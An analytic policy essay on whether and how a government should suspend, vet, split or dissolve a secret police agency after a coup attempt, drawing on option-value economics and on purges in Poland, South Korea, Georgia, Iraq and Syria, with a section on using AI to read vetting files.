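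Suspension can also produce information that waiting cannot. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases where people can learn about an action without taking it from cases where they can learn only by taking it. In their example, an oil company cannot know whether there is enough oil off the California coast until it drills exploratory wells. When learning requires action, the argument for taking some action is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann think this is the less common case for environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down.

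The Directorate's case is a mixture of the two. Investigators can read its files and interview the agencies that use its reports without closing anything, but they may not find out whether the police can take over its work until the police have to try. Stopping work in a few district offices might be enough to find out, depending on what a pilot can detect. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) warns that some of the standard conclusions need changing when development can happen by degrees instead of all at once.

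### The case for speed

People who want to dissolve the Directorate at once can accept all of this arithmetic and still argue that the example uses the wrong numbers. After a coup attempt, they may well be right.

Their most obvious complaint is that 10 is too low for six months of continued abuse. An agency that watches its critics will go on intimidating them, and one that also makes arrests may do far worse. But the early gain would have to exceed 48, more than half of the 90 points the staff assign to all the later benefits of closing the Directorate. That is plausible if the agency is killing people. It is less plausible for surveillance alone, much of which a suspension would stop anyway.

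Waiting also gives officers time to destroy evidence, as the Stasi's did when they shredded their files. Shredding does harm in itself and makes the investigation less likely to succeed. If it brought the chance of detecting that the country needs the Directorate below about 0.21, waiting for the result would be pointless. Advocates of speed are right that a slow inquiry can lose its value, but the remedy is to seal the archive today. Dissolving the whole Directorate would do little more to protect the evidence.

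The danger of a second coup is a stronger argument for acting now. Suppose that waiting gives the officers a chance to overthrow the government, and that a successful coup would bring a loss of 500 instead of the expected 63. Dissolving the Directorate now would then be better if it removed a coup risk of more than about 7%. Officers who took part in a coup attempt last week could easily pose a risk that high.

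The calculation depends on how much dissolving the Directorate reduces the risk. Dismissing 12,000 people who know how to use weapons could increase it. Collecting the weapons and arresting the plotters would probably reduce it more, and the minister could do both without dismissing the officers who catch spies. If those measures cut the risk from 10% to 2%, the remaining risk would no longer justify dissolving the Directorate at once.

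Waiting also carries a political risk, because the coalition that would vote to close the Directorate today may fall apart and the public may lose interest. In the original example, delay would have to create a 60% chance of losing the reform to justify acting now, which is a lot for six months. But here the value of a successful dissolution does matter. If it were 900 instead of 90, a 6% chance of losing the reform would be enough. So someone who believes that the Directorate is the main obstacle to democracy, and that the opportunity is fragile, is being consistent in refusing to wait.

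Irreversibility can be an advantage. In Traeger's model, having another option later can never make the decision-maker worse off, which is true if whoever decides later wants what the minister wants. If the Directorate's allies win the next election, they will decide whether to reopen it, and a suspended agency with its staff and equipment intact would be very convenient for them. Witnesses who expect it to return may also refuse to testify.

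Suppose that, in the example, opponents have some chance of reopening a suspended Directorate but no way to restore a dissolved one. Reopening would cause a loss of 5 and forfeit the later benefits. Suspension remains better than dissolving now until that chance reaches about 70%. If a successful dissolution is worth 900, the threshold falls to about 7%. A reformer who has watched a secret police force survive several changes of government could reasonably think the chance is higher than 7%.

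One weakness of this argument is that the permanent steps may not stop the people they are meant to stop. Opponents who regained power could pass a new law and recruit a new secret police. Losing the interception system would slow them down, but destroying the files would remove evidence against them. The minister should therefore consider whether each irreversible step would be harder for her opponents to undo than for a later democratic government. If it wouldn't be, she is giving up her own flexibility for little protection.

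Suspension is still a good reply to most of these arguments. In the combined case above, where dissolving now was worth 35 and waiting 27.3, a suspension would be worth about 45 if opponents had the same 30% chance of reversing it. Advocates of speed have shown that leaving the Directorate alone is a bad idea. To justify dissolving it now, they also have to show that a suspension would fail or not last.

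### When waiting is irreversible too

The permanent losses discussed so far have come mostly from acting, but waiting can cause them too. If officers use the six months to kill a witness, the minister cannot undo it. Sunstein makes the same point about environmental rules, where irreversibility "might well lie on all sides". Cutting carbon emissions commits money that nobody can get back, while failing to cut them leaves gases in the atmosphere for centuries.

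*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two opposing effects. If a policy has costs that nobody can recover, that is a reason to wait, because the harm it addresses may turn out to be smaller than people feared. If it prevents permanent damage, that is a reason to start early, because the harm may turn out to be larger. Dismantling the Directorate early risks discovering that the country needed it after all, while waiting risks discovering that its officers were more violent than anyone had realised.

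The US government briefly had similar language in its guidance on analysing regulations. A 2023 draft, quoted in a public comment by the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), noted that deferring a rule can bring useful information but may be especially costly when the rule protects against irreversible harm. According to Dudley, the Office of Management and Budget issued a final version that November, then withdrew it in February 2025 and returned to guidance from 2003.

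In the example, the staff can subtract the expected permanent harm of waiting from the 63. If that harm is more than 38, dissolving now is better than waiting. The staff should estimate this harm separately from the early gain of 10, or they may count the same abuse twice. They should also compare each kind of harm with the step that would prevent it. Protecting witnesses prevents one permanent loss without causing another, so there is no reason to delay it until the decision about the Directorate.

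Pindyck's review of climate research shows how hard it can be to tell which effect is larger. In several models that left out catastrophes, the unrecoverable costs of cutting emissions mattered more, which favoured moving slowly. Models with catastrophes could favour earlier and stricter action, but only if the chance of catastrophe depended strongly on the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. The same condition applies to a coup. If the army might overthrow the government whatever happens to the Directorate, that danger is serious but is no reason to dissolve the Directorate this month.

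Economists had studied climate policy for years and still disagreed about the direction of the effect. A minister with a week to decide should not expect to settle by calculation whether to wait, but she can reject the idea that waiting is automatically the cautious choice.

### What the numbers leave out

All the probabilities in the example are invented, and real ones would be little better. No ministry has records of enough dissolved secret services to work out that there is a 70% chance the country can do without this one. The thresholds are therefore more useful than the totals. The staff may not know whether the chance of losing the reform is 10% or 25%, but if they agree that it is well below 60%, they can move on. They should then test changes to several estimates at once, since moderate errors in several of them can together reverse the result.

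There is not much evidence on how large these values are in practice, even for forests. The OECD's chapter describes a study of Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what respondents would pay on average for the improvement. Neither finding transfers exactly to a secret police force, but the Costa Rican one suggests that the minister's staff would probably gain more from finding out which attacks the Directorate has actually prevented than from refining the formula.

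A more serious problem is that nobody may learn anything during the wait. Waiting is worth 63 only if someone uses the six months to find out whether the country needs the Directorate. Otherwise it is worth 15, less than dissolving the agency today. Bernanke similarly argues that uncertainty gives investors no reason to delay if it will not shrink soon. Governments often announce a review to put off an argument, and a review without staff, access or a deadline belongs in the 15-point row of the table. Before choosing to wait, the minister should be able to name the investigators, the documents they will see and the findings that would change her mind. If every possible finding would lead to the same decision, she should make that decision now.

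Her own position can distort the choice too. The example weights points now and points in six months equally. If she counted the later points at only a fifth of their value, dissolving the Directorate now would be worth 13 and waiting 12.6. No sensible government discounts the near future so heavily, but a minister who expects to lose her job by the spring might, because she would get the credit for acting and someone else would deal with the consequences.

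The totals also combine losses that fall on different people. Delay mostly harms the government's critics, because they are the ones under surveillance. If the minister dissolves a service that the country needed, the harm falls on the victims of the next attack, who could be anyone. If she gave the abuse during the six months five times as much weight, the early gain would rise from 10 to 50, and dissolving the Directorate now would beat waiting by 65 to 63. Economics can't settle whether five is the right weight. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept a worse period now in return for a better one later, as people who have lived under the Directorate for years may be.

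Some losses may not belong on a single scale. Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique, and that treating its loss as equal to a sum of money misunderstands why they cared about it. Destroying a family's only record of what happened to a missing son is a similar loss. The staff can put 160 points on a failure of counterintelligence and get a useful answer about timing, but if the plan would burn that record, they should describe the loss to the minister in words and leave it out of the total.

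## Choosing whether to dissolve, vet or split an agency

The calculations about waiting treated the Directorate as a single unit to keep, suspend or dissolve. But suspension only postpones deciding what happens to its 12,000 officers and their work. The minister has four basic choices, which differ in how much of each she could later reverse.

| Choice | What the state can still recover | What it may lose for good | Time it takes |
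|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | All the skills, and the option of dismissing people later | Evidence and witnesses that disloyal officers can reach | None |
| Vet officers one by one | The skills of those who stay and, for a while, of those wrongly rejected | Officers who leave rather than wait for a verdict | Weeks or months, plus appeals |
| Dismiss everyone | The law, the budget and the buildings | Most of the staff, after a few months | Days to order, years to train replacements |
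| End the organisation and move its functions | Any function that moves with its staff and equipment | Working links between the functions | Weeks to set up new bodies, after months of design |

A minister who keeps everyone can start vetting next month, and one who is vetting can still dismiss everyone if the results are terrible. Reversing a mass dismissal is much harder. She can also combine the choices, as Poland did when it dissolved its secret police, vetted the officers who wanted to stay and moved some of them to a successor body.

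### A model of the choice

*Purging the Police in Nascent Democracies* (Nalepa and Piotrowska, 2024) presents a formal model of this decision for new democracies that inherit an authoritarian security service. In the model, a vetting body makes the decision and wants officers who are both competent and moderate. Competent officers have skills that a law-abiding state can use, such as investigating fraud. Moderate officers have no strong attachment to the old regime. The vetting body knows roughly what share of officers are competent (c) and what share are moderate (m), but it can't tell which ones without reading their personnel files.

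The two traits are independent in the model, so the share of suitable officers is c × m, or cm. If 70% are competent and 70% are moderate, just under half are both. A suitable officer is worth 1 and any other officer 0. Recruiting and training a replacement costs t, and reading a file costs s. The average value per post is then:

keep everyone = cm

dismiss everyone = 1 − t

vet = cm + (1 − cm)(1 − t) − s

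Vetting keeps the suitable officers and replaces the others, but it adds the cost of reading each officer's file. It is better than dismissing everyone if s is below cm × t, and better than keeping everyone if s is below (1 − cm)(1 − t). The table uses invented costs of 0.5 for a replacement (cm) and 0.15 for reading a file (s).

| Share of suitable officers | Keep everyone | Vet | Dismiss everyone |
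|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | **0.5** |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With these costs, vetting is the best choice when between 30% and 70% of the officers are suitable. Reading the files is most useful in this range because dismissing or keeping everyone would lead to the most mistakes. When very few or nearly all of the officers are suitable, the files mostly confirm that blanket decision, so reading them isn't worth the effort.

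The values suit a country that mainly needs good detectives. In the basic model an unsuitable officer is worth 0, the same as an empty desk, but an officer who has just joined a coup could do real damage by staying. If each unsuitable officer who stays does harm worth 1, keeping everyone in the best pool is worth only 0.6. Vetting is then the best choice for that pool too, and remains so until 90% of the officers are suitable.

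The basic model also assumes that the files always reveal the truth. Nalepa and Piotrowska's fuller version allows for the possibility that officers may have destroyed the evidence. If half of the officers are suitable and the costs are as above, vetting is worthwhile only when the evidence against an unsuitable officer has at least a 60% chance of surviving. This gives a minister who wants to vet another reason to seal the archive on the first day.

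Nalepa and Piotrowska show that vetting cannot deter every unsuitable officer from applying to be rehired, even though officers know what is in their own files. If only suitable officers applied, the vetting body would have no reason to read the files and would rehire every applicant, so unsuitable officers would start applying too. When replacements are expensive to train, the model has an outcome in which every officer applies. The minister therefore should not treat an application as evidence that an officer is suitable.

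### Poland's verification commissions

Poland's communist secret police employed 24,308 officers in 1989. The first democratic government dismissed them all, then let those under 55 apply to work for the new state. In 1990, commissions in the country's 49 regions judged the applicants. Each commission included members of parliament, the new local police chief, a representative of the new security service and a trusted activist. Most commissions had little more than a few weeks to review hundreds of files.

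Of the 14,034 officers who went through verification, 10,439 (74%) passed. Passing did not guarantee a job, because the new service had only about 5,000 vacancies. Verification gave the state a list of people it could hire. Without them, rebuilding the service's skills would have taken an estimated eight to ten years of training.

Rejection rates ranged from 7% to 79% across regions, and revenge does not explain the pattern well. Gdańsk had seen heavy repression, but its commission approved more than 90% of officers. Nowy Sącz had hardly any dissidents, yet its commission rejected almost 70% of officers without interviewing any.

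Nalepa and Piotrowska sorted 42 of the commissions by how long they took and how many officers they rejected. Seventeen spent longer than average on each application, which the researchers count as a selective purge. Thirteen were quick and harsh, and twelve were quick and lenient. To test the model's logic, they compared neighbouring regions with similar population density and similarly skilled officers but different records of repression.

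In Rzeszów, where the secret police had been brutal, the commission decided 206 applications in three days and rejected 54%. In Tarnów, where repression had been milder, the commission took 19 days to decide 139 applications and rejected 39%. This fits the model, since both regions had relatively few officers with useful skills, and the commission with the more extreme pool worked faster and rejected a larger share. Bydgoszcz and Włocławek had more officers with such skills. The Bydgoszcz commission, which faced the more repressive force, took 20 days, while the Włocławek commission took seven.

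That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because Bydgoszcz rejected 35% of its officers and Włocławek 34%. The careful commission may have picked the right 35%, but nobody has shown that it did. Nalepa and Piotrowska offer the pairs as illustrations, not as a statistical test. By their main measure, average past repression was also the same in the quick, harsh regions as in the quick, lenient ones, so extremism alone did not determine whether a hasty commission was harsh or lenient. The model is a good guide to what the minister should ask, but the Polish data are weak evidence that commissions reasoned this way.

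About nine in ten rejected officers appealed. Appeals succeeded in 75.5% of cases in the regions where commissions had been quick and harsh, and in 60.7% where they had reviewed applicants carefully. Successful appeals probably explain why the average commission rejected 48% of its applicants although only 26% failed nationally. Haste made decisions more likely to be overturned, but even careful commissions lost most of their appeals. In Tarnów, the commission's members resigned together when the government introduced the appeals process.

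Appeals are meant to protect innocent officers, but they can undo a purge almost completely if the people who run them are not independent of the guilty officers. After the 2014 revolution in Ukraine, commissions reviewed nearly 70,000 police officers and dismissed 7.7%. According to Nalepa and Piotrowska, 93% of those dismissed got their jobs back in an appeals stage that insiders of the old regime had reportedly added. That left about 0.5% of the force permanently dismissed.

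The Polish figures also give a rough estimate of how long vetting takes. The average commission spent 12.9 member-hours on each application, though this is probably too high because it counts the whole period the commission sat. At that rate, vetting the Directorate's 12,000 officers would take about 155,000 hours, or nine months for 100 full-time staff. Dismissing people by rank or party membership, as Iraq's occupation authority did when it removed Baath Party members from public jobs, takes far less time because nobody has to read the files.

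### South Korea's repeated dissolutions

Vetting can remove disloyal officers and still leave their successors with the same powers. South Korea's military intelligence command is a recent example. The government created it in 1977 by merging the counterintelligence units of the army, navy and air force. It changed its name several times after political scandals, but its functions and powers hardly shrank, according to Financial News's *Counterintelligence command to be dissolved after 49 years* (2026).

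South Korea dissolved its military counterintelligence command and replaced it in 2018, and the word "counterintelligence" returned to the replacement's name in 2022. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, the new command sent personnel to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission and ran teams for arresting politicians. Bahk reported that prosecutors later charged its former chief, Yeo In-hyung, with offences related to insurrection.

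In June 2026 the defence minister at the time, Ahn Gyu-back, announced that the government would dissolve the command again. He argued that nobody can carve rotten wood, as Lee (2026) reported in *Rotten wood cannot be carved*. The plan divided the command's work among separate organisations:

- A new Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters took over counterintelligence, intelligence on the defence industry and cybersecurity.
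- A new Defense Security Support Group took over security inspections and the investigation of leaks and other security incidents.
- The ministry's investigation headquarters took over national security cases, as well as the power to run joint investigations under martial law.

The government also promised to abolish several functions, including monitoring military personnel, collecting intelligence for use in promotions, and "reputation gathering", which meant asking people what they thought of an officer. Such information gave the command power over the careers of the people it was supposed to protect.

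Under the plan, a senior auditor from outside would serve as inspector inside the new headquarters. A committee of civilian experts would report to the minister, a new unit in the ministry would supervise the intelligence bodies, and the National Assembly would receive regular reports. The ministry also wanted a law to define lawful counterintelligence work and punish officers who went beyond it.

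The government took a long time to design the split but carried it out quickly. *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the new headquarters came into existence on Friday 31 July and held its opening ceremony the following Monday. The launch came 51 days after the announcement, almost as fast as the Directorate plan. By then, nearly 20 months had passed since the martial law attempt, and an advisory committee had recommended the split in January.

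Critics objected that the split would make the country less safe. The newspaper Metro's *Counterintelligence command dissolved as information war grows* (2026) describes fears that investigators would respond to spies more slowly once separate bodies handled intelligence, security and investigations. The ministry had promised to exclude people involved in the martial law attempt or other misconduct, and some staff complained that everyone now looked like a suspect. A retired general said dissolving a whole organisation over some of its problems was excessive. The ruling party replied that specialisation would strengthen counterintelligence against North Korea (Kim, *Ruling party answers calls to impeach Ahn*, 2026).

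No published evidence settles this, and three months of secret work would be too short to settle it anyway. Public anger is a poor guide. More than 75,000 people had signed a petition to impeach Defense Minister Ahn by late June, but *Impeachment petition against defense minister tops 75,000 as reform backlash mounts* (Bahk, 2026) attributes much of the opposition to Ahn's plan to merge the military academies.

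Later reporting raises a different worry, that the plan abolished less than it promised. In October, Seoul Shinmun's *Illegal surveillance if they do, dereliction if they don't* (2026) found that both of the new bodies still gathered information on people's reputations. Critics feared that the vague rules on background checks and information gathering would allow surveillance of civilians. As the title suggests, a counterintelligence officer could break the law by asking about someone's reputation or neglect a duty by not asking. The state also still held files on the activities of 590,000 former service members.

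Keeping the files is defensible if they are sealed, but much less so if the successor bodies can access them. Parliament can at least ask about this through its intelligence committee, which audited the new headquarters on 30 October, according to a photo report by Jeong (2026).

### When a new name is no reform

Renaming the Directorate is easy to reverse because it changes so little, so reversibility alone is a weak reason for a cautious minister to choose it. Based on the impact scores, a new name would barely weaken the country's ability to catch spies and would do almost nothing to improve its protection of elections.

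Renaming an agency can still do harm by using up political support for reform. A government that has announced the end of a notorious agency will struggle to persuade parliament to end it again a year later. In South Korea, support for doing so returned only after an attempt to impose martial law.

To tell whether a reform is more than a change of name, the minister's staff can compare the agency's functions before and after. For each function, they should ask what an officer can no longer lawfully do, who can refuse an officer's request, and which records and budget the officer has lost. If little has changed, the reform is mainly a change of name. South Korea's 2026 plan is a real change by this test, because an officer who gathers intelligence no longer belongs to the organisation that investigates the suspect. But reputation gathering survives, which shows that a ministry can pass the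 test for one function and fail it for another.

A real split is also reversible. If the separate bodies fail to share information, the government can merge some of their functions without having to train new staff, but a president who wanted a powerful command back could do the same. The new headquarters rests on a presidential decree, which a later president could presumably replace more easily than a law. The planned law on counterintelligence work would therefore matter more than the buildings and badges, although a parliament that supported the president could repeal it.

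### Georgia's clean sweep

Georgia is probably the most successful case of a government dismissing almost everyone in an agency. Before the Rose Revolution of November 2003, its police extorted money from drivers and trafficked drugs and weapons. Mikheil Saakashvili's new government considered replacing officers gradually, but according to the World Bank's *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, it decided that the force would soon corrupt any honest recruit.

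The purge model leaves out the effect of colleagues on an officer's suitability. If a bad organisation corrupts good officers, the vetting body can choose every individual correctly and still end up with a corrupt force.

According to the World Bank, Georgia's government fired all 16,000 traffic police in a single day, giving them two months' pay and an amnesty for past crimes. Kakachia and O'Shea, in *Why does police reform appear to have been more successful in Georgia*, also give a figure of about 16,000, but for police officers in general, and warn that the old interior ministry kept poor records. The World Bank's figure may therefore be too high for traffic police alone. The dismissals were certainly extensive, since the new patrol police kept only 15% of the old officers.

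After Georgia reformed its police, more than 70% of Georgians said in a 2010 survey that they trusted them, compared with about 30% of Russians and under 35% of people in Kyrgyzstan who trusted theirs. Over 40% of respondents in Kyrgyzstan suspected the road police of taking irregular payments, while a negligible share did in Georgia. Georgia also rose in Transparency International's corruption index, from between 124th and 128th of 133 countries in 2003 to 68th of 178 in 2010, according to Osmanov's *Police Reform in Georgia*. That index covers the whole public sector, so police reform can explain only part of the rise.

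Dismissal was one of many changes. The government raised police pay nine- or tenfold and paid it into bank accounts, so officers no longer depended on their superiors for cash. Drivers paid fines at banks. Undercover officers worked alongside ordinary ones to see who took bribes, and citizens could report abuse to a 24-hour hotline. Nobody can say how much the mass dismissal would have achieved without these measures, since the pay rise alone would have changed the kind of person who applied.

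Georgia also had unusually good conditions for replacing its entire traffic police. The force did almost nothing for safety, so the country lost little while it trained replacements, and many observers thought the roads became safer. The public wanted change, and the new government had firm control of the state. The government also had money, though it raised some of it by questionable methods. Stanford CDDRL's *Police Reform in Georgia* describes how it turned to foreign donors and requisitioned funds from business owners.

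Critics accept much of this success but point to what the reform left out. Just Security describes it as highly centralised and as putting speed before gradual institutional development. Kakachia and O'Shea, who call the reform only a relative success, report that acquittals became almost impossible and that prisons were overcrowded and brutal. In 2007 the police used excessive violence against protesters. *Reforming the Police in Post-Soviet States* concludes that the reform transformed the police but made Saakashvili's government more reliant on them.

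Georgia's government had also merged the ministry that succeeded the Soviet KGB into the interior ministry. South Korea later did the opposite, separating functions so that no single body could use them all against politicians. Georgia's case is therefore good evidence that mass dismissal can help end everyday bribery, but not that it protects a country from a political police force. The Directorate's offences were political, and new officers with the same commanders and powers could repeat them.

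### Questions that decide the choice

The minister first needs to know where the fault lies. If it lies with particular officers, vetting can remove them. If the organisation corrupts whoever joins it, vetting will not be enough, and she should consider replacing most of the staff or moving the good ones elsewhere. If the powers themselves are the problem, she has to abolish or divide them, whichever staff she keeps.

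She also needs to know whether the work can stop while new people learn it. Georgia could do without its traffic police for a while. In Poland, police training took about three years and rebuilding the security service's skills needed eight to ten, and foreign spying would continue in the meantime. The longer the training takes, the stronger the case for keeping at least some officers, under supervision if necessary.

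The answers will differ between parts of the Directorate, so the choice should differ too. The unit that watched the government's critics should close, and no other body should take over its work. The officers who catch spies could move to a successor body after vetting, with temporary supervision until then. The 40 interception operators should be among the first to be vetted because the system needs 25 of them. Armed units that joined the coup should leave duty immediately, but permanently dismissing every member can wait until investigators know who gave the orders.

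Sorting the units first also leaves fewer officers to vet. If 3,000 of the 12,000 officers do work the country needs to continue, 100 people reading files at the Polish rate would finish in about ten weeks instead of nine months.

Moving officers to a successor body can allow the old agency to survive, so the minister should decide the successor's powers before she decides its staff. Otherwise the transferred officers will be the only people who know how the work is done, and they will probably design the new service to look like the old one.

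### What an AI could contribute to vetting

An AI model could make the files quicker to read by transcribing handwriting, summarising a 300-page career record, and finding every other file that mentions the same officer. If this cut the reading cost in the example from 0.15 to 0.05, vetting would be the best choice whenever between 10% and 90% of the officers were suitable, instead of between 30% and 70%. Governments that dismiss everyone because they can't read thousands of files in time would have much less excuse. The size of the reduction is a guess, though, and interviews and hearings would still take time.

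If reading the files cost less, vetting would also be worthwhile when less of the evidence survives. In the example, the minimum chance of evidence surviving that would justify vetting would fall from 60% to 20%. But a model can't read destroyed records, so an officer who destroyed the worst parts of a file may look the same as one who never did anything wrong. A summary that calls both files "clean" would hide the difference. The model should report which years and types of document are missing, and the commission should treat a suspicious gap as a reason to interview someone, not as proof of guilt.

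The opposite mistake is to condemn an innocent officer. Nalepa and Piotrowska exclude it by assuming that suitable officers never have false evidence against them. This simplifies the mathematics but is unrealistic for a secret police archive, which may contain gossip, grudges and reports that informants made up for money. If 6,000 of the Directorate's officers were suitable and the AI wrongly flagged 5% of them, 300 people could lose their careers. Turkey's FETÖ-Meter added points to a person's score for the conduct of relatives, and a language model could make similar inferences without an explicit scoring rule.

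It would be safer to use an AI to check the commissions. Poland's rejection rates ranged from 7% to 79%, partly because the officers differed, but some people surely lost their jobs because of the region they lived in. The ministry could give the same 100 files to several commissions and compare the verdicts. An AI could then search the remaining cases for officers with similar records and opposite results, and the commissions would have to explain or reconsider those results. A mistake by the AI would waste some of the commissioners' time, but no one would lose a job because of that mistake alone.

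The AI cannot decide what should disqualify an officer. One captain may have followed illegal orders for years and then refused to join the coup, while another kept a clean record because nobody asked him to do anything difficult. Choosing between them requires a judgment about what the new service is for. The minister should publish the criteria before the commissions start reviewing files. Each officer should be able to see the documents behind a summary and respond to them before someone who can change the verdict.

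## Putting the steps in order

In 2003, the American-led occupation of Iraq dissolved the army before it had a working system for paying the soldiers, a full set of their records or another force to do their work. Within months it had some version of all three. The minister could also close units too early, even if she has correctly chosen which of the Directorate's units to close, vet or move, because nobody has justified the order of the AI's seven steps.

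### Iraq's two orders

The American pre-war plan for Iraq would have kept part of the Iraqi army. RAND's *After Saddam* (2008), a study of the occupation written for the US Army, describes guidance that President Bush endorsed in March 2003. Under this guidance, army units would stay in their bases and help with reconstruction, because sending hundreds of thousands of soldiers home at once would leave them with nothing to do. Three to five divisions would become the core of a new army, while the Americans would disarm and dismantle the Republican Guard and the paramilitary forces. About 25,000 full members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party, just over 1% of state employees, would lose their government jobs.

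Paul Bremer, who had never worked in Iraq, arrived on 12 May to run the occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA). His first order, on 16 May, barred the top four ranks of the Baath Party from public jobs. It also removed officials in the top three layers of each ministry, even if they were not senior in the party. Bremer expected the order to affect about 20,000 people. Pfiffner (2010), in *US Blunders in Iraq*, puts the number between 85,000 and 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers.

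The second order, on 23 May, dissolved the armed forces, the defence ministry and several other bodies. Pfiffner counts 385,000 people in the armed forces, 285,000 in the interior ministry and 50,000 in presidential security units. The sum of these figures overstates the job losses, because the occupation recalled the police, as Bremer points out in *How I Didn’t Dismantle Iraq’s Army*. RAND cites roughly 350,000 men put out of work.

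The soldiers had received no pay since February, and thousands were protesting. Some had begun to register for emergency payments. According to Pfiffner, an American colonel negotiating with Iraqi officers had received 137,000 applications for reinstatement by mid-May, when Bremer ordered the talks to stop. The CPA announced monthly stipends in June and set up the programme in July, more than five weeks after dissolving the army. Former professional soldiers received $50 to $150 a month, depending on rank, and conscripts received a single payment of $40.

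The protests stopped when the CPA announced the stipends. By January 2004 about 280,000 people were receiving them, which would have cost at most $42 million a month if everyone had been paid at the rate for generals. The CPA's one-year contract for help in training the new army, by comparison, was worth $48 million. The money was evidently available, so the CPA could have announced the payments on the day it dissolved the army.

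The ministry's personnel records had disappeared in the looting. Former staff later brought the CPA several hard drives containing the records, and the CPA used them to draw up the stipend lists and vet recruits. The CPA had assumed that anyone above colonel was probably a senior Baathist. The records showed that some generals had never joined the party and some junior soldiers held high rank in it, so the CPA had to revise some of its policies. In the spring of 2004 it also discovered that the Iraqis who built its database had hidden party membership and criminal records from other users, so some of its earlier checks had missed this information.

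The replacement force took even longer to build. The first battalion of the new army, 700 men, graduated on 4 October, 19 weeks after the old army was dissolved. By early December about a third of its soldiers had stopped reporting for duty, partly because other security forces paid better. In April 2004 the second battalion came under fire on its way to the fighting in Fallujah and refused to go on.

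### Who approved the second order

Bremer insists that the government considered the decision carefully. He writes that he sent a draft to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld on 9 May and to other senior officials the next day, received detailed comments from the Pentagon, and briefed the president by video on 22 May. The British Iraq Inquiry's *Security Sector Reform* quotes RAND's finding that the decision was made in Washington before Bremer left for Baghdad.

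Others remember it differently. Pfiffner reports that Secretary of State Colin Powell was out of town and heard nothing about the order, and that the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told Powell she was surprised too. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said nobody had asked the chiefs for advice. Bremer says that General David McKiernan, the commander on the ground, cleared the order. McKiernan calls this "absolutely false". One of Bremer's team had apparently relied on what someone on McKiernan's staff said over the telephone.

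Much of both accounts could be true. A draft can pass through a dozen offices without anyone comparing it with the existing plan, even when that plan calls for the opposite, as it did here. Bremer mentioned the dissolution near the end of a three-page letter to the president and took the lack of questions as approval. Pfiffner suspects that the vice president made the decision, but the evidence is little more than the silence of the vice president's staff. The minister should send any step that reverses an earlier decision back to the people who made that decision, and state the change in the first line.

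### Bremer's and Slocombe's defence

Walter Slocombe, who drafted the order as Bremer's national security adviser, argued that "the army disbanded itself". He was largely right. On 17 April General John Abizaid, then deputy head of US Central Command, reported that no organised Iraqi units remained. Looters had wrecked the barracks. A British general who helped train the new army told the Iraq Inquiry that the CPA had no choice.

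Critics reply that the soldiers had gone home because the Americans asked them to. US aircraft had dropped leaflets telling them not to fight and, according to Pfiffner, promising that those who complied could serve in the post-war army. Colonel John Agoglia told Slocombe that the soldiers were waiting to be recalled. If so, the order removed very little military strength, since the units had already gone, but it ended the soldiers' hope of returning to work.

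Bremer's political argument is stronger. In an interview with ADST, which records oral histories of American diplomats, he says the two main Kurdish leaders told him the Kurds would secede if he recalled the army. Shia leaders feared that the Americans intended to install "Saddamism without Saddam". The army had killed huge numbers of Kurds in the 1980s and of Shia in 1991, and by Bremer's count the two groups made up 80% of the population. Its officers were mostly Sunni and its conscripts mostly Shia, many of whom hated serving.

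Bremer also cites a case from the spring of 2004, when US Marines recalled one brigade of the old army to restore order in Fallujah. Several Iraqi ministers resigned or threatened to, and he says the whole brigade went over to the enemy. This happened a year into the occupation, in one of its most hostile cities, so it is weak evidence of what a recall in May 2003 would have done. It does support his claim that other Iraqis would have been furious.

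These are good reasons not to bring back the old army under its old commanders, but they don't justify leaving the soldiers unpaid for weeks. The CPA could have announced stipends and recruitment for a new force on the same morning it announced the end of Saddam's army, without needing barracks or frightening the Kurds.

### How much of the insurgency came from the orders

Pfiffner argues that the two orders fuelled the insurgency by leaving hundreds of thousands of people humiliated and without an income, many of them armed and trained. Even a small fraction would have been enough to matter, since 1% of the 350,000 would have been 3,500 fighters. The International Crisis Group, cited by RAND, interviewed former soldiers and found nationalism, injured pride and nostalgia for the army's privileges.

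Most of the conscripts were Shia, while the insurgency that grew during 2003 was mainly Sunni. The total number of unemployed soldiers therefore overstates the number of likely recruits, and the officers matter far more. Many Sunni officers would have resented losing their dominance whatever Bremer had signed. Bremer argues that those who joined the insurgency must have had political reasons, since they were receiving stipends, which is a fair point about 2004 but not about June 2003.

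Peek (2023), in *Should history rethink Paul Bremer’s role in the Iraq war?*, accepts that the orders hardened Sunni resistance but thinks they helped prevent something worse. Peek, a former State Department official, thinks the Shia majority might have risen against the Americans if the United States had seemed to be restoring Sunni rule. This is plausible but impossible to check, since Shia leaders had other reasons to wait for elections they expected to win. Peek still calls the dissolution too sudden and too broad.

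The orders probably made the insurgency larger and more capable, but nobody can say by how much. Because they came a week apart, their effects are hard to separate from each other, let alone from those of the looting and the shortage of foreign troops. There is better evidence that the delay in paying people was avoidable and did some harm.

### Syria since December 2024

The Strategic Studies Institute's *Lessons of the Iraqi De-Ba'athification Program for Iraq's Future* (2012) identified Syria and Libya as the Arab countries for which Iraq's experience might be most relevant. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, and, as in Iraq, much of the army had dispersed before anyone abolished it.

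Syria's new authorities did some things in a better order, starting to collect weapons before they formally dissolved the army and security agencies on 29 January 2025. But they built the new army largely from the rebel factions that had won the war. In March 2025 gunmen loyal to Assad attacked the new security forces on the coast, and fighters on the government's side responded by killing civilians from the Alawite minority, to which Assad belongs. More than a thousand people died. Hundreds more died that July in fighting around Suwayda, a mainly Druze city in the south.

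In January 2026 Syria's government fought the Kurdish-led force that controlled the north-east, then agreed at the end of the month to absorb it in stages. A year after dissolving the old army, Syria was still assembling the new one from groups that had recently fought each other.

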